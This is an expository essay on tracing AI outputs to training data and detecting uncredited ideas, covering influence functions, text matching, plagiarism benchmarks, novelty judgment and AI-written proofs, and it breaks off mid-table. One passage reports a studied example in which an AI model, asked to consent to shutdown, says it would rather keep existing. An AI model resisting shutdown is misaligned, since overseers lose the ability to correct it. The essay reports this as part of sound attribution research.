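Setting ε to 0 changes nothing, while setting it to −1/n removes z, because the extra term then cancels z's share of the average. The method calculates how fast θ changes as ε moves slightly away from 0, and assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to −1/n.

At the lowest point, the gradient of the total loss (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero. Extra weight on z tilts the slope by ε × g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the parameters have to move until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature H, which measures how quickly the slope changes along the way. If the curvature is high, a small move is enough. Per unit of ε, the parameters move by −H⁻¹g(z), so setting ε to −1/n gives

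change in θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹g(z).

Multiplying this by the gradient of the output's own loss gives the effect on the output:

change in the output's loss ≈ (1/n) × g(output) · H⁻¹g(z).

If the result is positive, removing z would make the output less probable, which means that z supported it.

The mean of a list is a model simple enough to check by hand. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and let the loss on each number x be ½(θ − x)². The θ with the lowest average loss is the mean, 3. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature is 1. The estimated effect of removing the 6 is therefore

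¼ × 1 × (−3) = −0.75.

Removing the 6 leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2, so the true change in the mean is −1. The estimate of −0.75 falls short because it uses the curvature from before the removal. Three-quarters of that curvature remains afterward, and dividing −0.75 by 0.75 gives −1.

Suppose the output is the number 4. The gradient of its loss is 3 − 4 = −1, so the formula predicts that the loss will rise by (−1) × (−0.75) = 0.75. The loss actually rises by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2, so the estimated effect on the output has the right sign but is only half the true size.

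The estimate improves as the list grows, because each number has less effect on the mean. For n numbers, the predicted change is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so the error would be negligible with a billion numbers. The serious errors in estimates for language models have other causes.

### What large models require

For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient is a list of 8 billion numbers, and the curvature is a table with 64 billion billion entries. No computer can store that table, let alone invert it. The simplest solution is to ignore the curvature and compare the gradients directly. A document then scores highly if training on it would push the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the output would.

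Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a better approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables. This let the team, mostly at Anthropic, study models with up to 52 billion parameters, though their calculations included only one type of layer.

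Another approach compresses the gradients. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) reduced the gradient for each training passage to about 65,000 numbers, using random combinations that roughly preserve how similar two gradients are. The compressed gradients for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes.

Searching the documents also takes a lot of computation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimate that ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. They instead scored a sample of 5 million passages (about 2.5 billion tokens). Smith's article could appear in the ranking only if it were in that sample.

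The derivation also assumes that training has minimized the loss, but developers usually stop before then, and the curvature may be zero or negative in some directions. Researchers add a small constant to the curvature to make the calculation work, but it instead estimates roughly what would happen if the parameters had to stay close to their final values. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against this substitute because retraining would have taken too much compute and they did not expect its results to match EK-FAC's estimates.

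The scores rely on so many approximations that they need testing. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They blamed errors in the curvature estimate and uncertainty about whether training had converged. They also raised a more basic problem, that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behavior. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on three kinds of task and found that none was best at all of them.

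### Influencing a fact and stating it

Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the training documents that most influence a model's factual answer are often not the ones that state the fact. They took an 8-billion-parameter model and about 5,400 facts, and ranked all 365 million training passages in two ways. One was their own influence method, TrackStar. The other was BM25, a standard search formula that looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight.

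BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. It put at least one in its top ten for 84.5 percent of the facts, compared with 51.5 percent for TrackStar. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a passage from each top ten, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points and BM25's by 0.83.

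Many of TrackStar's passages gave the model a basis for guessing. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For the prediction that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California who shares his first name. With larger models and longer training, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often, but the gap did not close.

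The extra training step is an imperfect test of influence. If a model has already learned a fact thoroughly, more training on a sentence that states it will change little, even if the model first learned the fact from that sentence. Chang and colleagues suspected this kind of effect for the most common facts.

Sindlinger and colleagues studied the same question in 2026 by retraining a model. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

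The first model had learned about 660 (20.5 percent) of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia. The second model lacked only 261 of these. Some of the others may have survived because the filter missed alternative names. The test was also multiple-choice, so a model could sometimes pick the right answer from loose associations, and removing one fact could make it less likely to choose the wrong answers to a question about another. Even so, a model can evidently often produce a fact when most or all of the sentences that state it have been removed from its training data.

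For the facts that did disappear, the researchers checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. On the Wikipedia model, at most 26 percent of any method's top ten results mentioned both names. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, 66 percent of the top results mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' findings, though the models were tiny by current standards and the team trained each one only once.

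*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the scoring methods caused part of the gap. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned these facts only from the researchers' documents, yet most influence methods ranked those documents badly.

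The standard loss was a major cause. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient for that token contains the factor 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 for a token predicted with 50 percent probability, but only 0.01 for one predicted with 99 percent. Once the model has learned a fact well, the words that state the fact therefore contribute very little to a document's score, and the surrounding words outweigh them.

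Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. The share of the right documents that were found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They then tried the new loss on an older test used in *TRAK* (2023). In this test, researchers remove the top-ranked documents, retrain the model and see how many facts it loses. With *TRAK*'s own method, the drop in accuracy grew from 8 to 40 percent, so the corrected scores had found documents that mattered more.

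Some documents that state a fact may have scored too low in earlier studies because the model had learned them too well. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the facts that survived in the retraining experiment did so regardless of the scoring method.

### Influence across wording and languages

Influence functions are attractive for tracing ideas mainly because they do not depend on shared words. The early evidence on this comes from Grosse and colleagues, who compared models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replies that it would rather keep existing and learning.

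For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases with this answer but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One said that Anglican churches in colonial America had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science fiction story in which the computer Hal learns that the crew is leaving. The next described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the answer but had the same theme of wanting to stay alive.

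The researchers also translated this exchange and one other into Korean and Turkish, and measured the influence of the ten English passages that had scored highest for each original. The passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but more in larger models. If this holds generally, an English article could affect what a large model writes in Korean, and a search for matching words would not find the connection. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only two exchanges and ten passages for each.

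The same study found that a training passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A sentence that names Smith and then describes her argument might therefore help a model recall the argument from her name, but not her name from the argument, which is the direction attribution requires.

Ruis and colleagues compared questions that ask for a fact with questions that require a calculation, using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential passages 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. The answer to a calculation appeared 7.4 percent of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though the sample contained many of the intermediate results.

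The influential passages tended to show how to do the calculation. For questions asking for the slope of a line between two points, passages with the formula, in mathematical notation or in code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The same passages also tended to influence the models' answers to other questions of the same type. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure from many examples and were not looking up stored answers. They acknowledge that the models may have relied on specific documents too rare to turn up in the sample, but consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

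The experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues offer some support for the broader pattern. They removed sentences with particular grammatical constructions and checked which sentences had the highest influence scores. Many of the top results lacked the construction but contained something related. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For this construction, related sentences became more common among the top results as the amount of training data grew. But the models were smaller than any that Grosse and colleagues studied, and grammar is very different from an argument in a scholarly article, so the results provide little evidence about translation or procedures.

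All these studies examined pretraining. Grosse and colleagues point out that their results therefore help to explain how the model became able to produce a response, but not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

### Matching the words

OLMoTrace searches the training data for exact wording from a model's answer, without using gradients. Searching the OLMo training data directly would be slow because they contain 4.6 trillion tokens, so Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the text in advance by the words that follow it, like entries in a dictionary. To look up part of an answer, the program finds where it would belong in this order, and the longest match must be right next to that place.

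The program does this from every starting point in the answer and keeps the longest matching phrases. It then keeps only the rarest of these, judging by how common their individual words are. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's speed test, it keeps at most 23 phrases. The program retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, then ranks all the retrieved documents with BM25. The whole search took 4.5 seconds on average.

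In one demonstration, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace found the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, so the phrase was not new, but the fan fiction is itself based on Tolkien's work. If a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, OLMoTrace picks ten at random, so the original might not be among them. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it.

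The method fails when text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Renaming variables doesn't change what a program does, but each new name broke up a matching phrase, and the remaining fragments appeared in many unrelated programs. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method's.

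The parts of an output that match training documents may not be the important parts. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 percent were in its decision.

### Learning to recognize a source

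A third approach is to train a program to pick out the source of an answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) created 3,537 encyclopedia articles about fictitious people, places and concepts, so that models could not have learned the facts anywhere else. They then further trained nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on these articles and several variants of them.

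The variants make it harder to find the source by its wording alone. Some paraphrase an article and keep its facts. Others put the facts needed for the test questions in a new context. A third group, called anti-documents, keeps an article's topic, names and much of its wording but removes or changes those facts. A program that only looked for similar text would rank an anti-document highly, even though the anti-document cannot be the source of the answer.

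The researchers asked the model five questions about each article, directly and in four disguised forms. Their program, ScoringModel, uses text embeddings and the model's internal activity to convert the model's answer and each document into lists of numbers. It was trained on examples with known sources to give an answer and its source similar numbers, and to give anti-documents numbers further from the answer's. The researchers used 80 percent of the articles for training and the rest for testing.

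They compared it with eleven existing search methods and with SteerFuse, their own method, which needs no training examples. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a measure of whether reading a document moves the model's internal state towards the answer. The scores are the percentage of the time that a correct source appeared among the top ten documents, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
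| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Key words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel had the best average for every form of question, but it found a source for fewer than one in five indirect questions. These questions require several steps or share few words with the article, so they are probably the most similar to a scholar's request for help with a half-formed argument.

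The test was also easier than the real task. It involved only a few thousand articles and their variants, whereas real training data contain billions of documents. ScoringModel was also trained on thousands of answers whose sources the researchers knew, and nobody has such examples for the ideas in an ordinary model's pretraining data.

A paraphrase counted as a correct answer, just as the original article did. This makes sense when the goal is to find a document that contains the facts, but it means the test does not measure whether a method can tell an original from a retelling. Li and colleagues also caution that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer.

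| Approach | What it compares | What it needs | What a high score suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence functions | Gradients for the output and the document | The model and its training data | Removing the document would make the output less probable |
| Text matching | Exact wording | The training data | The same phrases occur in the document |
| Learned ranking | Learned representations of the answer and the document | Candidate documents, usually the model, and examples with known sources | The document contains the facts in the answer |

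### Models that name their own sources

All of these methods start after the model has written its answer. Source-aware training instead teaches the model to cite its pretraining documents itself. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues proposed it in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). In principle, each document has an identifier, such as a title or a code, and the model learns to produce the identifier along with what the document says.

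Training a model with document identifiers would give it a way to link what it learns to source documents, but the model could still cite the wrong document, or one that agrees with the answer but did not influence it. Checking the citations would require retraining the model without the cited documents or a good estimate of their influence. The method also cannot trace sources for a model trained without identifiers.

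Identifiers would not settle who deserves the credit either, because Smith's article and Brown's review would each have a correct one.

### From tracing facts to tracing ideas

Most tests of these methods use facts, because researchers can list the documents that state a fact. A program can find the sentences about Warsaw and Poland by searching for the two names. An argument has no such pair of names, and different authors may break it into different steps. This makes it hard to list the documents that contain a given idea, whether to check a method's answers or to retrain a model without those documents.

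The influence on an output is also usually spread over many documents. Grosse and colleagues scanned millions of passages for a 22-billion-parameter model and found that the top 1 percent, or tens of thousands of passages, accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the passage would make the whole response about 10 percent more probable. The researchers concluded that the responses they examined came from the combined effect of many passages rather than from one or a handful.

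Repetition makes the documents behind a fact harder to find. Yu and colleagues varied how many differently worded training documents stated each invented fact. With one document per fact, standard EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70 percent of the time. With 50 per fact, only 45 percent of the right documents were in its top 50. The score for *TRAK*'s method fell from about 90 percent to below 10. The corrected scoring did far better, but the experiment treated the 50 documents as equals, and none was the source of the fact in the others.

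Suppose the training data contain Smith's article and 50 later works that explain her argument, including Brown's review. If all 51 had the same influence on the scholar's paragraph, Smith's article would account for about 2 percent of that influence. Its share would probably be smaller, because the later works are more likely to use the scholar's terminology and to come up in the same contexts. Retraining without Smith's article would barely change the paragraph, just as removing one of several overlapping papers from a prompt would barely change the output.

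That result would correctly measure the article's direct influence on the model. But it leaves out Smith's influence on the other authors, some of whom might never have written about the argument without her. To include that influence, one would have to remove her article and every work that took the argument from it, directly or indirectly. Deciding which works to remove would require a history of the idea, and anyone who had that history would already know about Smith.

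Outsiders usually cannot attempt any of this, because they don't have the training data. OLMoTrace works for the OLMo models because the Allen Institute publishes theirs. Liu and colleagues note that any company with access to its model's full training data could run the same search. But *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that commercial services do not disclose what they trained on. The scholar who used ChatGPT could not even check whether Smith's article was in its training data.

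## Whether an old idea can be recognised in new words

The scholar can't search ChatGPT's training data, but anyone can compare the essay with published papers. A match with Smith's article would show that she published the idea first, though not that she influenced the essay.

### Why matching words is not enough

Plagiarism checkers such as Turnitin traditionally look for runs of words that also occur in a large collection of papers and web pages. Suppose one paper contains the instruction "Sample several answers to each question and measure how similar they are" and another contains "Generate multiple solution attempts per query, then compute their semantic agreement." Both describe the same procedure, but they share no words, so such a checker would find no match.

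Detecting a reworded idea requires finding the earlier paper, then comparing the two texts to judge whether the idea is the same. In citation recovery, most failures came from the search, even though the task made clear that a source was missing.

Software that detects AI-written text doesn't replace either step. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found that AI-generated research proposals were easy to tell from human ones. In a follow-up test, a classifier that saw only titles and abstracts was right 98.6 percent of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But detecting AI-written text doesn't show whose ideas a proposal contains, and many researchers now use AI legitimately to polish their own work.

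### Thirteen experts look for copying

In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, which involved more than 100 researchers, judges rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi suspected that experts miss copying unless told to look for it, so they instructed 13 experts to presume that a proposal was plagiarized and to search for its sources.

The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with the research agent from Si's study, which looks up papers and then writes proposals. Twelve experts each chose three proposals, out of five on offer, that were closest to their own field. The other 14 documents were examples that Si's team and the developers of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, had already published. The experts often spent more than an hour on a single proposal, and scored each one from 1 to 5:

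| Score | Relation to earlier work |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | The method matches, step by step, that of one or two earlier papers |
| 4 | Much of the method is a mixture from two or three earlier papers |
| 3 | Clear similarity to earlier papers, but no exact correspondence |
| 2 | Slight resemblance, mostly novel |
| 1 | Completely novel |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They wrote to the source papers' authors and adjusted the scores according to the replies. After this check, 12 of the 50 documents (24 percent) still scored at least 4. Including claims that no source author had verified raised the total to 18 (36 percent). Only two documents scored 1.

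The source authors were more lenient than the experts. Gupta and Pruthi told their reviewers that these authors had lowered the score by one point in 33.3 percent of cases and by two or more in 22.2 percent. This makes the 12 confirmed cases more credible, because people might be expected to exaggerate how much others had taken from them. It also means the six unconfirmed cases deserve less weight, because many might not have survived the same check.

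### One proposal and its source

One of the documents, from Si's study, proposes "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answer. Gupta and Pruthi traced it to "Generating with Confidence", a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun. The main steps correspond:

| Step | AI-generated proposal | Lin, Trivedi and Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
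| 1 | Have the model work through the same question several times | Sample several answers to the same question |
| 2 | Compute how similar in meaning each pair of solutions is | Score the similarity of each pair of answers |
| 3 | Connect the solutions in a "resonance graph" | Use the scores as the strengths of the links in a graph |
| 4 | Estimate uncertainty from the properties of the graph | Estimate uncertainty from the properties of the graph |

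Suppose a model is asked five times for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once. In either method, the four matching answers form a tight cluster and the fifth is only weakly connected to it, so Canberra gets high confidence. If all five answers were different, the graph would have no cluster and confidence would be low.

The third row shows how new wording can hide an old method. The name "resonance graph" adds nothing to the procedure, since this graph and the one in the 2023 paper both have answers as points and similarities as links. But the name makes the graph sound new, and someone who searched for it would be unlikely to find the 2023 paper. The experts in Si's study had read proposals like this one without noticing the overlap.

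The match doesn't show how the method got into the proposal. The agent may have taken it from a paper it retrieved, although Si's team had told it not to copy or build on those papers, or the model may have learned it in training. Lin and colleagues still had the method first, and a researcher who published the proposal unchanged would be claiming credit for their method.

### Objections to the 24 percent

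The study didn't ask its 13 experts to review human-written proposals while presuming plagiarism, so it can't show that AI systems copy more than people do. When a reviewer raised this, Gupta and Pruthi had Claude 3.7 Sonnet search existing peer reviews of 990 human-written conference papers for concerns about plagiarism. The share of papers with serious concerns ranged from 0.8 to 6.3 percent, depending on the conference.

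This comparison is unfair to the AI systems. The reviewers of those 990 papers were doing ordinary peer review, and Gupta and Pruthi's own study rests on the argument that experts miss plagiarism when they aren't looking for it. If Si's judges overlooked copying in AI-generated proposals, the conference reviewers probably overlooked some in human papers too.

Two reviewers also worried that people who presume plagiarism will see it everywhere. Gupta and Pruthi compare the instruction to telling a programmer to look for bugs. The programmer finds more bugs, and others can confirm all of them. The analogy works well for a score of 5, because anyone can check a step-by-step match like the one above. It works less well for a score of 4, because most research combines earlier methods, and an expert could probably find two or three partial predecessors for many good human papers in an hour.

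The sample was small and not random. Forty of the 50 documents came from Si's agent. The 50 include ten published examples that the first author, one of the 13 experts, had already checked in a preliminary study, finding heavy overlap in six. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error would put the figure between about 14 and 37 percent. Gupta and Pruthi call 24 percent a lower bound, since more experts per proposal might have found more sources. But they might also have corrected each other's scores downwards, as the source authors did. The systems are from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the search on proposals from current models.

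The team behind The AI Scientist rejected the accusation, arguing that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors commonly make. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't refute that. Byeongjun Park, a researcher whose method resembled one in an AI-generated manuscript, said the two were close but not similar enough to count as plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi reply that the findings would matter even if people copied just as often, because machines make copying so easy that reviewers could face far more of it.

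Part of this dispute is about the word "plagiarism", which usually implies wrongdoing. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) uses "automated plagiarism" for misattribution caused by the way a model generates text, not by any researcher's intent. Under that definition, the proposal based on Lin's method counts as plagiarism whether or not anyone meant to copy the method. The same mistake made by a person through cryptomnesia would also count, though many people would call it an accident.

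The study is good evidence that AI-generated proposals can contain nearly complete methods from earlier papers without credit, and that experts can miss this, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Detectors and deliberate copies

In their second experiment, Gupta and Pruthi created plagiarism on purpose so that they would know the right answers. They had an agent based on GPT-4o write 480 proposals, each restating the idea of a single published paper in new words. They then tested whether versions of GPT-4 and Claude could detect the copying under three conditions.

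In the first setting, the detector received the proposal together with its source, so it only had to judge whether the idea was the same. In the second, it received the proposal alone and had to recognize the source from what it had learned in training. In the third, it could search Semantic Scholar for similar papers before deciding.

The models identified the copying with acceptable accuracy only in the first condition, when they had the source in front of them. Memory and search were both inadequate. Turnitin also failed, as did OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions by searching the literature. The bottleneck in this test was therefore finding the source. But the copying was more flagrant than in the 50 documents, which probably made it easy to recognise. All 480 proposals were also plagiarised, so the test can't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag an original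 one.

The checks built into research agents have the same weakness. The AI Scientist tested its ideas for novelty with simple keyword searches and classed micro-batching, a well-established way of training on a little data at a time, as an original contribution. Such a check can be worse than no check, because the person running the system may take a search that finds nothing as evidence that the idea is new.

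### Finding the sources among 100,000 papers

Searches have improved since then, at least within a fixed collection. PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions, used to have entrants mark exactly which paragraphs of one document came from another. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) explains that the organizers decided this matters less now that models can paraphrase so heavily, and for 2026 they returned to finding the source documents.

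For *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had four language models merge related scientific papers into new ones. A model first combined two abstracts and shortened the result, then used it and the two originals to write a full paper. It was told to paraphrase and not to copy long passages. In most cases it then merged that paper with a third source, and sometimes a fourth. Entrants had to find the sources of 200 such papers in a collection of 100,000.

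| Method | Sources in the top 10 | Sources in the top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching numbers | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| Embeddings | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| BM25 (shared words, with more weight on rare ones) | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Best entry (BM25 and embeddings, sentence by sentence) | 85.4% | 96.3% |

BM25 compares only words, but it succeeded where traditional text matching failed because it adds up matches of single words from anywhere in the paper, whereas a traditional checker needs several identical words in a row. A model that rewrites every sentence of a paper on relevant component analysis still has to use that term. Two-thirds of the generated papers drew on physics, and most of the others on computer science, where such terms are common. BM25 would have far fewer distinctive words to match in a philosophical argument written in everyday language.

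The winning team searched with each sentence separately, which worked better than searching with groups of up to ten. This is probably because a merged paper has several sources, and a long passage mixes clues from all of them, while a single sentence is more likely to concern only one.

The organizers also selected papers whose sources a search could plausibly find. Two models scored each candidate for traces of its sources. GPT-5.4 picked 50 papers per generating model, favoring those with recoverable but not obvious traces, which a real plagiarist would have no reason to preserve.

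A second set of 543 papers had no such filter. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, wrote each one after receiving three papers at once, with guidance only on length. The winning team's program was not tested on this set. Of the programs that were, the best ranked 79.7 percent of the sources in the top ten, and another ranked 92.5 percent in the top 100. Most programs found a larger share of the sources than in the main set, but they were less likely to rank a correct source first, and there were more papers on which every program failed.

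Some of these failures may be due to the test papers rather than the programs. Even in the filtered set, no program found any source for one paper. Its abstract was about digital health tools and mental well-being, while its two sources were about turning stories into videos and about image-recognition models. The generating model had apparently used neither source and produced an unrelated paper. Greiner-Petter and colleagues ask whether some papers in the unfiltered set contain enough of their sources to count as plagiarism.

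A high score in the competition also means only that a program found the papers the organizers supplied, which may not be where the ideas originated.

### Judging whether an idea is new

Once a search has found the relevant papers, someone still has to decide whether the idea is already in them. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested this step alone with a benchmark called RINoBench. They took 1,381 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023, and used a language model to write a short description of each paper's idea. The correct answer for each idea was the average of the reviewers' novelty scores, converted to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). They kept only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed.

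Each model received the idea with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related works, and had to rate its novelty on a five-level scale and justify the rating. Schopf and Färber calculated an F1 score for each level. This score is high only if the model finds most of the ideas at that level and seldom puts other ideas there. GPT-5 had the highest average across the levels, at 17.2 out of 100. None of the seven models correctly identified any of the "not novel" ideas.

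These results are about as bad as guessing. Picking a level at random for each of the 277 test ideas would give an average F1 of about 18.5, given their mix of scores. GPT-5's answers were off by 0.93 points on average, while always answering 3 would have given an average error of 0.86.

The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered 90 percent of the reviewers' points about what earlier work had already done, and under 1 percent of its own points of this kind lacked support in the supplied abstracts. Its coverage was high partly because its explanations were long, with more than one extra supported point for every point the reviewers made. A list of overlaps doesn't show whether they make up the whole idea or only its ordinary background.

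Newer models have not done better. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, gave the test to six models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 17.1, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.1. Most of the models rated nearly every idea 3 or 4. Gemini 3 Pro did recognize some "not novel" ideas, but it missed every idea at level 4.

Schopf and colleagues believe that the models encode more information than their scores reflect. To test this, they had nine open models reason about an idea, recorded each model's internal activity at the end of the reasoning, and trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the reviewers' score from it. This raised the average F1 to between 20 and 25, slightly better than guessing. The classifier probably wasn't detecting a conclusion the models had reached, because the average was already 20.0 with activity from the first token of the reasoning, compared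 with 22.3 from the last. The classifier may have learned which kinds of idea ICLR reviewers tend to like.

RINoBench is an imperfect test of plagiarism detection. The reviewers scored "novelty and significance" together, so a low score can mean that an idea is new but unimportant. The model is given only related works from the paper's own reference list, so if the authors had copied an idea from a paper they didn't cite, that paper would be missing. Schopf and Färber also discarded cases in which the reviewers' arguments relied on papers outside the list, and those are probably the cases most like Smith's.

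A smaller test had more favorable results. In a study of how supplied papers influence research ideas, Wang and colleagues had a GPT-5.6 model score the novelty of 20 ideas on the RINoBench scale and compared its scores with those of three doctoral students. The correlation was 0.680 for novelty relative to the papers the ideas came from, and 0.504 for novelty relative to further papers found by a web search. The model seems to have ranked these ideas in roughly the order the students did. But 20 ideas on one topic are too few to outweigh the RINoBench results, and the students saw the same papers as the model, so neither correlation shows whether the search missed an important source.

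### Which step limits detection now

The search was the weaker step in Gupta and Pruthi's test, but for technical papers in a fixed collection, the weaker step is now probably judging what the search finds. The best program at PAN puts 96 percent of the sources on a list of 100 candidates, but someone then has to pick them out. Suppose that three of the 100 are true sources, and that a model wrongly reports copying in one in 20 of the others. It would wrongly flag about five papers, along with the three true sources. Nobody seems to have measured how often current models make this mistake.

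Some newer tools leave more of the decision to people. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) lists several, including OpenNovelty, which has produced reports on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions, giving the evidence for each judgment. This seems a better use of the models because their comparisons are more reliable than their scores. An editor can open the cited papers and check whether the steps match, as they do between the "resonance graph" and Lin's method.

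For Smith, the search is still the main obstacle. A search program may have access only to the title of her article and would probably find Brown's more recent review first. A careful judge would then correctly report that the scholar's idea is not new, and an editor who stopped there would tell the scholar to cite Brown.

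## Whether AI-written proofs credit the ideas they use

Missing credit is easier to detect in a mathematical proof than in an essay like the scholar's, because an expert can compare the proof's steps with those of an earlier one. But a proof can be correct without citing anything, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, will accept it. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, points out that such a check cannot show that a theorem is new.

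Two proofs of the same theorem can contain quite different ideas. *ProofDiff* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing AI-generated proofs argument by argument, uses as one example two proofs that the real numbers are uncountable, meaning no infinite list contains them all. The diagonal proof takes any list and builds a number that differs from the first entry in its first decimal place, from the second entry in its second, and so on, so the number can't be on the list. A measure-theoretic proof can cover the first entry with an interval of length 1/4, the second with one of length 1/8, and so on. Their total length is at most 1/2, so the intervals can't cover all the numbers between 0 and 1. Someone who uses the second argument has not taken the first, even though both prove the same theorem.

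Comparing proofs can also provide evidence against copying. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. That version proved that each step lowers the function by no more than the step before, provided the step size is at most 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. A second version, which the model did not have, raised the limit to 1.75/L, the best possible. GPT-5 Pro proved the result for step sizes up to 1.5/L. Bubeck checked that it had not searched the web, and its proof was a variant of the one in the first version, without the weighting of inequalities that the second version needed. So the model built on the paper in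 its input, and nothing suggests that it had seen the second version.

### Thirty-nine solutions

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that people have solved but not published. According to Harvard FAS, it was sometimes hard to tell in an informal first round how much of a solution came from the AI and how much from the mathematicians guiding it. For the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves, with no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how four systems did on ten problems.

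One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check the results. ProofCouncil (from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) and the UCLA Moonshot Harness mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions. Two or three experts refereed each one without knowing which system had written it. Nature described the test as the first in which mathematicians formally graded AI answers to research-level problems that were not in the training data.

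The organizers told the referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. A proof could therefore pass without crediting anyone. Seventeen solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems.

The referees flagged citation problems in 23 of the 39 solutions. Eleven omitted relevant work, eight cited work incorrectly, and four did both. Omissions were the usual fault in solutions that passed, and incorrect citations in solutions that failed:

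| Verdict | Solutions | Only missing citations | Only incorrect citations | Both | Neither |
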